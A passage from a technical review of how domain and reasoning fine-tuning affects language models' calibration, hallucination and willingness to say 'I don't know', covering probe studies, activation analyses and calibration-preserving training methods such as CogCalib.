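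The best calibrated of the four models, MedVLM-R1, is also a medical model. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about medical images, and its ECE was 7 points lower than LLaVA-NeXT's. Testing only those two models would suggest that medical training improves calibration. The difference in calibration between the two medical models may come from the training method, but they also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

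Differences in accuracy could also explain the gap in ECE. All four models had an AUROC close to 0.5, so their stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. ECE then mostly measures the distance between a model's usual confidence and its accuracy. For example, if two models stated 90% confidence in every answer, and one was right 62% of the time and the other 46%, their ECEs would be 28 and 44 points. These are close to the ECEs of Molmo and LLaVA-Med, but the difference would come entirely from accuracy. Du and colleagues' results tables give ECE and AUROC but not accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from accuracy and how much from confidence.

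The calibration gap between LLaVA-Med and Molmo also depended on the prompt, falling from 16.6 points to 3 when the models had to give several guesses. On SLAKE, one of the three image sets, Molmo became the worse calibrated of the two, with an ECE of 48.7 points against 41.7 for LLaVA-Med. With this prompt, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three sets, as it would be if the model gave the same confidence every time. Because the result changes this much with the prompt, it is weak evidence of a lasting effect of medical training.

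### Better calibration on basic medical facts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, found the opposite pattern with simpler questions. They took facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them, and turned each into one true and three false statements. One false statement was that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true.

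Three quarters of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "false" would be right 75% of the time. The open general models scored below 75% on average, while the two medical models scored above it.

| Model | Right on true statements | Right on false statements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" (hypothetical) | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Llama 3 models, average | 39% | 77% | 68% |
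| Phi-3 models, average | 63% | 73% | 70% |
| Ministral-8B | 48% | 79% | 71% |
| MEDITRON-7B (medical) | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| MeLLaMA-13B (medical) | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| GPT models, average | 69% | 88% | 83% |

Li, Wang and colleagues plotted calibration curves for the open models and described the medical ones as better calibrated overall. MeLLaMA-13B's curve was close to the ideal line at confidence above 0.5. MEDITRON-7B did less well, with overconfidence between 0.4 and 0.8 and accuracy that remained inconsistent at higher confidence. The general models' curves were erratic, showing overconfidence in some ranges and underconfidence in others.

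"Overconfident" may have an unusual meaning here. A model's confidence in its chosen answer to a true-or-false question can't be less than 50%, but these curves extend below that. Based on the formula in *Fact or Guesswork?*, they seem to plot the probability the model assigns to "true" against the share of statements that are true. If so, MEDITRON's overconfidence means it overestimated how many of these statements were true. It could still have been underconfident when it judged a statement false.

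The medical models also have an advantage in size. They have 7 and 13 billion parameters, while three of the four general models in the main set of curves have about 3 to 4 billion and the fourth has 8 billion. The medical models were much more accurate, which by itself brings accuracy closer to confidence. This is a benefit of medical training for a hospital, but the comparison doesn't show how the training changed the models' confidence, because Li, Wang and colleagues did not plot curves for the general models from which MEDITRON and MeLLaMA were made.

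The type of training may partly explain why these results differ from UltraMedical's. MEDITRON was made by continued pre-training on a large body of medical text, which in theory should preserve calibration better than fine-tuning on a small set of answers. Nobody has tested this explanation on released models. A test would require medical versions of the same model made by each method.

### Hallucination and awareness of limits

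Much of the other evidence against medical models concerns hallucination, the production of plausible-sounding content that is false or invented. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared specialised and general models on Med-HALT, a set of medical hallucination tests. The medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca had hallucination rates of around 60%, far higher than those of advanced general models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0.

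These models are badly matched because PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca build on Meta's early LLaMA models, while the general models date from 2024 and 2025, and several had been trained to reason at length before answering. A fair test of medical training would have included the LLaMA models without that training, but Kim and colleagues do not list them among the models they tested. They also had doctors check five models' output on real case reports for errors, but all five were general models.

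Their main score measures accuracy rather than calibration. It gives 1 point for a right answer and takes off 0.25 for a wrong one, so a model with accuracy $a$ scores

$$S = a - 0.25\,(1 - a).$$

A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.5, however confident it is. Some parts of Med-HALT come close to testing abstention, such as nonsense questions that the model should recognise as fake and multiple-choice questions with no correct option. However, the figure of around 60% does not show how the medical models did on those parts.

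Several other papers also favour general models:

- *MedHallu* (2025) finds that general models are better than fine-tuned medical models at detecting false medical answers written by others. This is a different skill from knowing when one's own answer is wrong.
- *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) matches models by size. LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate than LLaVA-Med, and Qwen3-VL was more accurate than MedGemma, on all five types of medical image. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different companies, so similar size does not make them a before-and-after pair.
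- *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives a median hallucination-free rate of 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones, although the medical models scored slightly higher on ordinary accuracy (88.7% against 85.2%, which could be chance). These medians appear to come from a later version of Kim and colleagues' study, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* explains the difference in hallucination rates between general and domain-specific models by saying that general models "maintain better uncertainty calibration". That may be true, but hallucination rates can't establish it, because a model that hallucinates often could still be well calibrated if it expressed low confidence in its hallucinated answers.

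MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, tests models' awareness of their limits more directly. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) report that models had trouble recognising what they did not know, adjusting their confidence, and noticing when a question gave too little information to answer. Their conclusion is about language models in general, so it shows that the problem exists in medicine but not that medical training makes it worse.

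*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses the same questions with two general models, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-5.5. It argues that knowing which answers are right, noticing that the right option is missing, and abstaining may be separate abilities. If so, a medical model could lose one and keep the others, as the earlier experiments on probabilities and abstention also suggest. The reanalysis includes no medical model, so it can't show whether this happens.

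General models set a low standard for abstaining on medical questions. MediQ, a medical dataset, was the one dataset in *AbstentionBench* on which they almost never abstained, even though its unanswerable questions contained no information about the patient. A medical model could match a general model on this test and still be unsafe.

### Reasoning training as a form of specialisation

Better matched pairs exist in mathematics and science. Reasoning training teaches a chat model to write out a long chain of working before it answers, usually with problems from these fields. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. At 70 and 32 billion parameters, these models are much larger than those in most of the fine-tuning experiments.

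The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or concern facts that have since changed. Others leave out necessary information or don't make clear what the user wants. For three of the four datasets on maths and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a shopper might be reduced to "How much money does she have left?"

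The reasoning models abstained less often on unanswerable questions, by 24% on average. If a chat model abstained on 60% of such questions, its rate would drop to about 46% if the figure is a relative fall, or to 36% if it means percentage points. The F1 score also fell, so any reduction in needless abstention did not make up for the loss. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, the subjects in which the models had specialised. On these questions, s1.1 became more accurate when an answer existed but often made up the missing information when it did not.

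Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The working often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer would miss them.

*AbstentionBench* suggests that rewards for correct answers bias models towards definite replies. Ravikumar (2026) makes the same argument in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Ravikumar also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on grade-school maths made a model more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training data contained no tools.

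However, rewards can't be the direct cause in these two pairs. Both reasoning models learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate worked solutions from stronger models, with no reward for correct answers. Their loss of abstention fits the simpler explanation that almost every training example ended in a definite answer. Their training method also makes them more relevant to domain fine-tuning, which is usually supervised too.

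In *AbstentionBench*, the Tülu models' abstention improved over the training stages before reinforcement learning, but not on questions with missing context, where it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that Tülu's training data contained few questions of this kind. The data did include the training portion of CoCoNot, another of the benchmark's datasets, so some of the gains on other kinds of question may come from training on similar ones. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model learns to abstain on the kinds of question for which its training data shows abstention.

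The 24% figure is an average over only two pairs of models, and it depends on an AI judge. The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, but its instructions included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could have influenced its decisions. The judge assessed both models in each pair the same way, so any such influence should affect the difference between them less than their individual rates. A system prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the loss a user sees will depend partly on the developer's instructions.

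### Law, finance and customer support

None of the studies named so far compares a released legal, financial or customer-support model with the general model it was made from. The 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* cover medicine, maths, biology and computer science papers, but none focuses on law, finance or customer support.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested general chat models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2, on questions about US court cases. None of the models was fine-tuned on law. People often cite the paper as evidence of harm in law, and Kim and colleagues cite it for hallucination in that field. Its results are good evidence that general models invent legal information, but they don't show whether legal fine-tuning makes a model more or less likely to answer that it doesn't know.

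The before-and-after experiments are slightly more relevant to models tuned on law. Shen and colleagues' models almost entirely stopped abstaining after training on invented business contracts, but the task was to memorise names, dates and addresses, and involved no legal reasoning. Wang and colleagues' law result comes from a model they had tuned on medical exams, so it provides little evidence about a model tuned on law.

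The mechanisms in the theory do not depend on the subject, so similar losses are plausible in all three fields, but their size could differ considerably because the training data differs. Medical exam questions always have an answer, while customer-support conversations often contain replies such as "Could you send me your order number?" or "I'll pass this to a colleague". *AbstentionBench* counts a request for clarification as abstention, so a model tuned on such conversations might still abstain, or even abstain more than before. If the company kept only the replies that solved a problem, the training data would be much more like medical exam questions.

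Fine-tuning on legal or financial data could also make a model express either more or less uncertainty, depending on the data. A lawyer's memo may say that the outcome depends on facts the client has not supplied, while bar exam questions each have one right option. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same prompts to a legal or financial model and the model it was fine-tuned from. The prompts would need to mix real questions from the field with questions about cases, statutes or companies that do not exist. Researchers would also have to report accuracy, calibration and the abstention rate for each kind of question.

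## Evidence from inside fine-tuned models

When a model stops saying "I don't know" after fine-tuning, the training may have destroyed the internal signal that separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Or the signal may survive but no longer affect the reply. A developer could reconnect a surviving signal with a little training but would have to rebuild a lost one. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by counting abstentions, so they have examined the activations inside tuned models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models lose only the expression of the signal, whereas plots by Shen and colleagues seem to show the signal itself disappearing.

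### What linear probes found

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers run the model on questions labelled answerable or unanswerable and record the activation $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on new questions, the layer contains information about answerability that a weighted sum can extract.

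Probes need to be tested on questions they weren't trained on. An activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can perfectly separate about 4,000 questions even if the labels are random. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a careful method that penalises large weights and, when testing on another domain, freezes the probe and the scaling of its inputs.

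Shi and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, then fitted probes to the tuned model to distinguish false-premise questions from normal ones in FalseQA. The probes had a high AUROC at every layer. Probes fitted to the model before tuning also kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the tuned model, so tuning had largely preserved the direction that separates the two kinds of question. The results were similar with full fine-tuning.

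The researchers then trained the tuned model on examples of answering "I don't know". Its honesty score on FalseQA, which had dropped during domain tuning, rose sharply after only 60 training steps. They argue that a model could not relearn the limits of its knowledge so quickly, and that its internal signal of those limits must therefore have survived domain tuning.

The speed of the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can learn to abstain more without learning when to abstain. In the fuller trial of this training, F1 on FalseQA rose from 56.5% to 68.6%, but the refusal gap fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points. Those figures imply that abstention rose from 50% to 86% on false-premise questions and from 26% to 65% on normal ones, so much of the recovery was a general tendency to decline to answer.

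The probe results are also limited, because a difference between probe and behaviour is evidence of damage only if it grew during tuning. The tuned model still abstained about twice as often on false-premise questions as on normal ones, so it must have kept some signal. Treated as a yes-or-no score, abstention has an AUROC of (1 + gap)/2, or about 0.62 here, where the gap is the difference between the two abstention rates. A probe that scores well above this shows that the activations contain more information than the replies reveal, but this can also be true of a model without domain-specific tuning. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne, 2025) found that probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters predicted whether a coming answer would be right better than the models' own stated predictions did.

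### What the probes may be detecting

FalseQA is poorly suited to testing whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A model can reject the premise of "Why does ice sink in water?" only if it knows that ice floats, whereas admitting ignorance about an invented company requires it to recognise that it lacks information. A probe fitted to FalseQA may detect a conflict with the model's knowledge, or just odd wording, and neither signal would help the model decline a question about an unfamiliar contract.

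*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) controlled for wording by comparing its probes with probes on the first layer, before the model has combined each word with its context, and found that the later layers did better. This comparison is particularly important for probes that score highly at every layer, as Shi and colleagues' do, because information in the earliest layers may come from the words alone.

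The same study found that unanswerable questions a model had wrongly answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined. The signal on those questions was apparently present but weaker. Lost knowledge and lost expression may therefore be matters of degree, and both could occur in one model.

Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne's probe comes closer to measuring the limits of a model's knowledge, because its labels record whether the model's own answer was right. They fitted it on trivia questions, and it generalized to other factual question sets but not to mathematical reasoning. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. They did not compare models before and after domain tuning.

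Even a good probe may miss some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations, not whether the answer is true. When a false answer comes from such an association, the internal process resembles correct recall. A tuned model could be making this kind of error when it gives an address in the style of its training data for a contract it hasn't seen.

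*Second Guess* (2026) uses the stability of a model's answers, without reading its activations, to decide when the model should abstain. The method improved a combined measure of risk by 9.50% in a Llama model before fine-tuning and by 10.75% after it. In a Qwen model, the improvement fell from 9.75% to 5.25%. The paper suggests that fine-tuning probably leaves this kind of uncertainty intact, but the Qwen result is evidence against this.

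### Activation plots after tuning on contracts

Shen and colleagues plotted the final-layer activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct at the last token of each input, before and after tuning it on the invented contracts. The inputs were common facts the model knew, the contracts, and the invented authors. In the starting model, the known facts were clearly separate from both invented sets. After full fine-tuning, all three groups overlapped, although learning the contracts should have moved only the contracts towards the known facts. LoRA reduced the separation similarly.

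They also measured how far activations moved along a direction associated with abstention. When they froze most of the weights during training, activations for contracts still moved substantially along this direction, but those for unseen inputs hardly moved. These models also retained more of their tendency to abstain. This links abstention to movement in a specific direction, whereas the theoretical bound covers only total movement. But freezing the weights changed both the movement and the abstention, so the result doesn't show that one caused the other.

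### Do the two results conflict?

The plots and the probes could both be accurate, even for the same model. Shen and colleagues chose the axes of their plots with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They applied it to their unanswerable questions about fictitious things. The axes therefore show how unanswerable questions differ from one another, which may have little to do with how they differ from answerable ones.

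Suppose known and unknown inputs differ by 1 unit in one of the 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. A probe that reads this dimension separates them almost perfectly. But a plot of two other directions, each with a standard deviation of 10 and no difference between the groups, shows complete overlap. The plots still show a real change, since the groups were separate on these axes before tuning, but the groups may remain separate in other directions.

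The choice of layer also matters because the final-layer activation determines the next token's probabilities. If a model used to begin with "I'm not aware" and now begins with a name, that activation must have changed, whether or not earlier layers still carry the signal. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* examined where abstentions form in Olmo-3-7B using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into token probabilities. Offering "Unknown" as an option raised that token's probability only in the later layers. If other abstentions also form late, a model that had lost only the expression of uncertainty would still show an overlap in the final layer.

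How heavily a model is trained may matter too, since Shen and colleagues trained their models until the models could recite the answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the number of training steps may be the only variable that affected how much its models hallucinated after learning new facts. The signal could persist through ordinary domain tuning but fade when a model memorises a set of records.

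A third possibility is that tuning shifts all the activations together. To study this, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though it never saw A again. Recall of A later declined slowly.

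They explain the collapse with a simplified model in which every fact has a shared component of strength $\alpha$ and a component of its own. If $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' activations, the activation $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}.$$

This rate is the same for every old fact, so the activations move together towards the kind of answer in the new data. The old answers become inaccessible, although the arrangement of the old facts barely changes. In the simplified model, removing the shared part of the update almost fully restored recall.

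A similar shift could remove abstention without affecting a probe's AUROC. Adding the same vector $s$ to every activation changes every probe score by the same amount:

$$w \cdot (h + s) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot s.$$

For example, suppose unanswerable questions score around +2, answerable ones score around −2, and the model abstains above zero. A shift of −5 moves the groups to −3 and −7. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed, but the model now answers every question. Shi and colleagues' transferred probes would look just as good after such a shift.

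A uniform shift moves all of Shen and colleagues' groups equally, so it would not by itself make them overlap. However, language models normalise the length of their activations at each layer. Once a large shared component dominates the activations, normalisation shrinks the remaining differences and can bring the groups close together. This could reconcile the two results, but Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, and nobody has shown that abstention behaves the same way.

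The better supported explanation for ordinary domain tuning is that models still represent their uncertainty internally but no longer express it. Whether this also holds for models trained to recite new records is an open question. Training can also change the internal signal. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning and training on "I don't know" both made uncertainty easier to read from a model's activations, and at earlier layers. If some training can strengthen the signal, other training might weaken it.

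### Restoring weights and steering activations

A probe can find a feature that the model never uses, as the forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* points out, so changing the model and observing its replies is a stronger test. Shi and colleagues did this by resetting about a fifth of the tuned model's weights to their values in the starting model, choosing weights that seemed important for abstention. They then applied a correction that brought the model's internal outputs on abstention examples closer to the starting model's. As a control, they reset the same number of randomly chosen weights.

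The table gives the refusal gap in points, averaged over their five test sets.

| Weights reset | Correction | Gap after HotpotQA tuning | Gap after MedMCQA tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 31.1 | 34.6 |
| Random | No | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Selected | No | 33.1 | 41.8 |
| Random | Yes | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Selected | Yes | 42.6 | 46.2 |

The selected weights did better than the random ones by 6 to 10 points in all four comparisons, which is causal evidence that tuning did not spread the damage evenly through the model. But after HotpotQA tuning, resetting the selected weights without the correction widened the gap by only 2 points. Average F1 rose from 52% to 66%, so most of the extra abstention must have been common to both kinds of question.

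The results also vary between tests. With the correction, the gap on non-existent concepts grew from 13.8 to 35.8 points after HotpotQA tuning, a real improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart. On FalseQA, the set used for the probes, the gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

This experiment can't show whether tuning destroyed the signal, because the restored weights come from the starting model. Restoring them would bring back the signal even if tuning had destroyed it. Resetting every weight, for example, would restore abstention whether or not the signal had been lost.

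Interventions that add a direction to the activations avoid this problem because they don't change the tuned weights. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tuned three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts the models did not know, which made them worse at recalling other facts. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many features, to find single features that restored part of the lost accuracy when adjusted. A copy tuned on known facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. Evidently, the tuned models still stored these facts but failed to recall them. The models had no abstention training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal for "I don't know" also survives tuning.

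An uncertainty signal that survives fine-tuning may also be hard to use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried to make models abstain by steering their activations. Confident errors changed only when the steering was strong enough to affect correct answers too. In a Llama model, abstention rose by 40 percentage points on confident errors and by 33 on correct answers.

### An earlier diagnosis of forgetting

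The idea that fine-tuning damages a model's internal sense of uncertainty also appears in earlier work on a smaller model. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, which is pre-trained to fill in hidden words. Across seven collections of text, its ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 points with 15% of the words hidden, and between 4.3 and 10.1 points with half hidden.

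They then tuned the model to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Inputs from different collections became harder to distinguish in plots of its activations. They also gave the tuned model ordinary encyclopedia text, for which neither label makes sense. Its average confidence on this text rose to nearly 100% after three passes through the training data, and was higher than its confidence on real pairs of questions.

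He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. However, they measured the calibration of word prediction only before tuning, so they inferred its loss from the plots and the rising confidence. Their plots, like Shen and colleagues', reduce the activations to two dimensions, which could hide a remaining separation.

One of their own results points towards lost expression. They trained some versions of the model to keep predicting hidden words during tuning. In one of these, the encyclopedia text was easy to distinguish from the other inputs in the activations, but the model's confidence did not fully reflect this difference and was less reasonable on that text than another version's.

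### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use known and unknown questions that look alike. Researchers could tune a chat model on 100 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU and keep the other 100 unseen. They would fit a probe to the tuned model using some authors from each half and test it on the rest. The same probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on the starting model, which knows neither half. A higher score would mean that the questions about the two halves are worded differently. Researchers would repeat the measurement from the first pass through the data until the model could recite the answers, each time recording how often it abstains on each half.

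The recovery test also needs a control. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) checked whether a model had lost old facts by retraining it on half of them and testing it on the other half. Accuracy on the old task had dropped to about 10%, but retraining brought it back to nearly 100%. Since the retraining half didn't contain the answers to the test half, the model must have kept them. That reasoning is weaker for abstention, because a model can learn a general habit of declining from any set of examples.

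Researchers could therefore run the 60 steps twice, once normally and once while removing the probe's direction from every activation, and measure the refusal gap on kinds of questions that are not in the recovery data. If the models have lost only the expression of uncertainty, the probe should still work in models that never abstain, and the gap should recover quickly only when the probe's direction is available. If they have lost the signal itself, even a newly fitted probe should do little better than chance, and the models should start abstaining again without the gap widening.

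## Trials of fine-tuning methods that keep confidence in line with accuracy

A developer can try to limit overconfidence without knowing whether fine-tuning destroys a model's internal signal of uncertainty or only stops the model from expressing it. Ordinary training keeps raising a model's confidence on questions it already gets right, and several research groups have changed the training to prevent this. Some add a confidence penalty to the loss. Others learn a range of adapters and average their predictions, or keep training the model on its original task alongside the new one.

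### Penalties on high confidence

Label smoothing changes the targets. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing spreads a small share $\epsilon$ of the probability evenly over all $K$ options:

$$t_y = 1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{K}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\epsilon}{K} \ \text{ for } k \neq y.$$

With four options and $\epsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target to 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. The gradient for each logit is still the model's probability minus the target. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99, ordinary training pushes its logit up by 0.01, while label smoothing pushes it down by 0.065. Confidence therefore settles at 0.925 on training questions the model has learned.

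A language model chooses from its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, so $K$ is much larger than four. Each wrong token has a target probability below one in a million, and confidence settles at almost exactly 90%.

Margin-based label smoothing leaves moderate confidence alone. It penalises the gap between the largest logit and each of the others only where the gap exceeds a margin $m$:

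$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the margin is 3. The gaps are 2, 4 and 5, which exceed the margin by 0, 1 and 2, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3.

The entropy penalty rewards the model for spreading its probability:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

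For two options, the entropy $H$ is 0.69 at an even split and 0.13 at 97% confidence.

These penalties may not work equally well on every model. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that label smoothing can maintain calibration during supervised fine-tuning, but is much less effective in some settings. They link the weaker effect to the size of a model's vocabulary and of its internal activations.

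### How CogCalib works

Wang and colleagues' method, CogCalib, applies one of these penalties only to questions that the model currently answers correctly, because their experiments had linked such questions to overconfidence. The method has four steps.

1. The model first trains briefly in the ordinary way to pick up the format of the answers. Otherwise a high loss might only mean that the model would have worded the answer differently. On two datasets with written answers, this step raised the AUROC of the loss for separating known from unknown questions from 0.73 to 0.89 and from 0.71 to 0.91.
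2. The model answers a sample of between 80 and 1,000 training questions. The program tries a range of loss thresholds and keeps the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, giving equal weight to the share of each that it sorts correctly.
3. Training continues, and any question whose loss is at or below the threshold $t$ counts as known. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would mean that the model gives the reference answer a probability of at least 61%. Known questions receive the penalty, and unknown questions receive only the ordinary loss.
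4. The program resets the threshold at intervals, for instance after each pass through the data, because the model keeps learning.

A question that starts as unknown therefore receives the penalty once the model has learned its answer, which stops memorised answers from inflating confidence.

The threshold sorted about 99% of multiple-choice questions correctly, partly because a model that gives the right option more than 50% probability has necessarily chosen it. For written answers, it sorted 84% correctly. There it failed to penalize about a fifth of the known questions and mistakenly penalized about a tenth of the unknown ones.

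### CogCalib against other methods

Wang and colleagues compared CogCalib with ordinary fine-tuning and three other methods. Dropout sampling averages four predictions, each made with a random 2% of the adapter's inputs switched off. The ensemble averages the predictions of three separately tuned models. Temperature scaling rescales the probabilities after training. The table gives Llama3-8B's ECE, in points, after LoRA tuning on each task.

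| Task | Ordinary | Dropout | Ensemble | Temperature | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, margin | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5 | 17.8 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
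| BoolQ | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |

The label smoothing version cut average ECE from 14.5 to 4.5 points without lowering accuracy on any of the five tasks. The ensemble was usually a little more accurate, reaching 88.0% on OpenBookQA against 85.6%, but it requires three models to answer every question, while CogCalib adds no computation at that stage.

Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering confidence overall. Adding ECE to accuracy gives the label smoothing version an average confidence of 86% to 89% on the first four tasks, close to the 90% at which smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.1$ settles. Choosing $\epsilon$ therefore amounts to guessing the model's error rate. This version's ECE was lowest on BoolQ, where accuracy was 90%, and highest on the small WinoGrande set, where accuracy was 80%. Qwen2.5-7B was already 90.6% accurate on OpenBookQA with ordinary tuning.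 Label smoothing only reduced its ECE there from 8.5 to 5.7 points, probably because the model had become underconfident.

The entropy penalty is harder to set. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the penalised loss on a learned question is lowest at the confidence $p$ that satisfies

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(V-1)\right] = \frac{1}{p}.$$

| $\beta$ | Confidence with the lowest loss | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | ECE on ARC-Challenge (points) |
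|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 82.2% | 15.4 |
| 0.075 | 93% | 81.8% | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 81.5% | 7.2 |
| 0.125 | 65% | 80.9% | 15.9 |

The first two columns are calculated from the formula using Llama 3's vocabulary, and the last two are Wang and colleagues' measurements. At $\beta = 0.125$, the formula predicts 65% confidence, which is consistent with 81% accuracy and an ECE of 15.9 points. At 0.05, the penalty has almost no effect, and an ECE of the same size comes from overconfidence. The result at 0.075 doesn't fit the formula, because confidence seems to have stayed near 97%. Even so, a small change in $\beta$ can evidently take a model from heavily overconfident to heavily underconfident.

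### CogCalib on unfamiliar subjects

Wang and colleagues also tested the models tuned on OpenBookQA on subjects they had not trained on. The figures are again ECE in points.

| Test set | Ordinary | Ensemble | Temperature | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Business | 18.4 | 14.1 | 16.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Culture | 17.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
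| History | 19.2 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| Psychology | 23.4 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

CogCalib with label smoothing roughly halved the calibration error on the last four subjects, and the version with the entropy penalty did better still. But with label smoothing, the model's confidence was no better an indicator that a subject was unfamiliar than it was after ordinary tuning. Assuming its accuracy was the same as with ordinary tuning, which was roughly true, its average confidence was between 88% and 90% on all four subjects, almost the same as on OpenBookQA. The entropy version may have done well by accident, because it was probably underconfident on OpenBookQA, so its lower accuracy on the other subjects was closer to its confidence.

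The most relevant trial for specialised models used the rewritten MedMCQA questions. ECE on health questions was 16.5 points with ordinary tuning, 12.5 with the ensemble, and between 7.9 and 9.4 with the three versions of CogCalib. On law questions, CogCalib reduced ECE from 22.6 points to between 14.1 and 17.0. With full fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, the label smoothing version of CogCalib raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.8% and reduced ECE from 29.8 points to 13.1.

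Wang and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and at least one, temperature scaling, looks badly fitted. It should bring average confidence close to accuracy on questions like those used to fit it, but theirs reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge only from 16.5 to 12.3 points. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced ECE from 26.1 to 4.6 points on a Llama-2-7B model tuned for the same task. In the medical trial, Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature to written answers but applied it to multiple-choice questions, which raised ECE on health from 16.5 to 36.8 points. CogCalib's lead over temperature scaling is therefore probably overstated.

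The published figures for Mistral-7B on unfamiliar subjects are identical to those for Llama2-13B, apparently because of copying errors, so they don't count as a separate test. The results also lack an ECE for the starting models, so they can't show whether CogCalib preserves good calibration or corrects earlier overconfidence.

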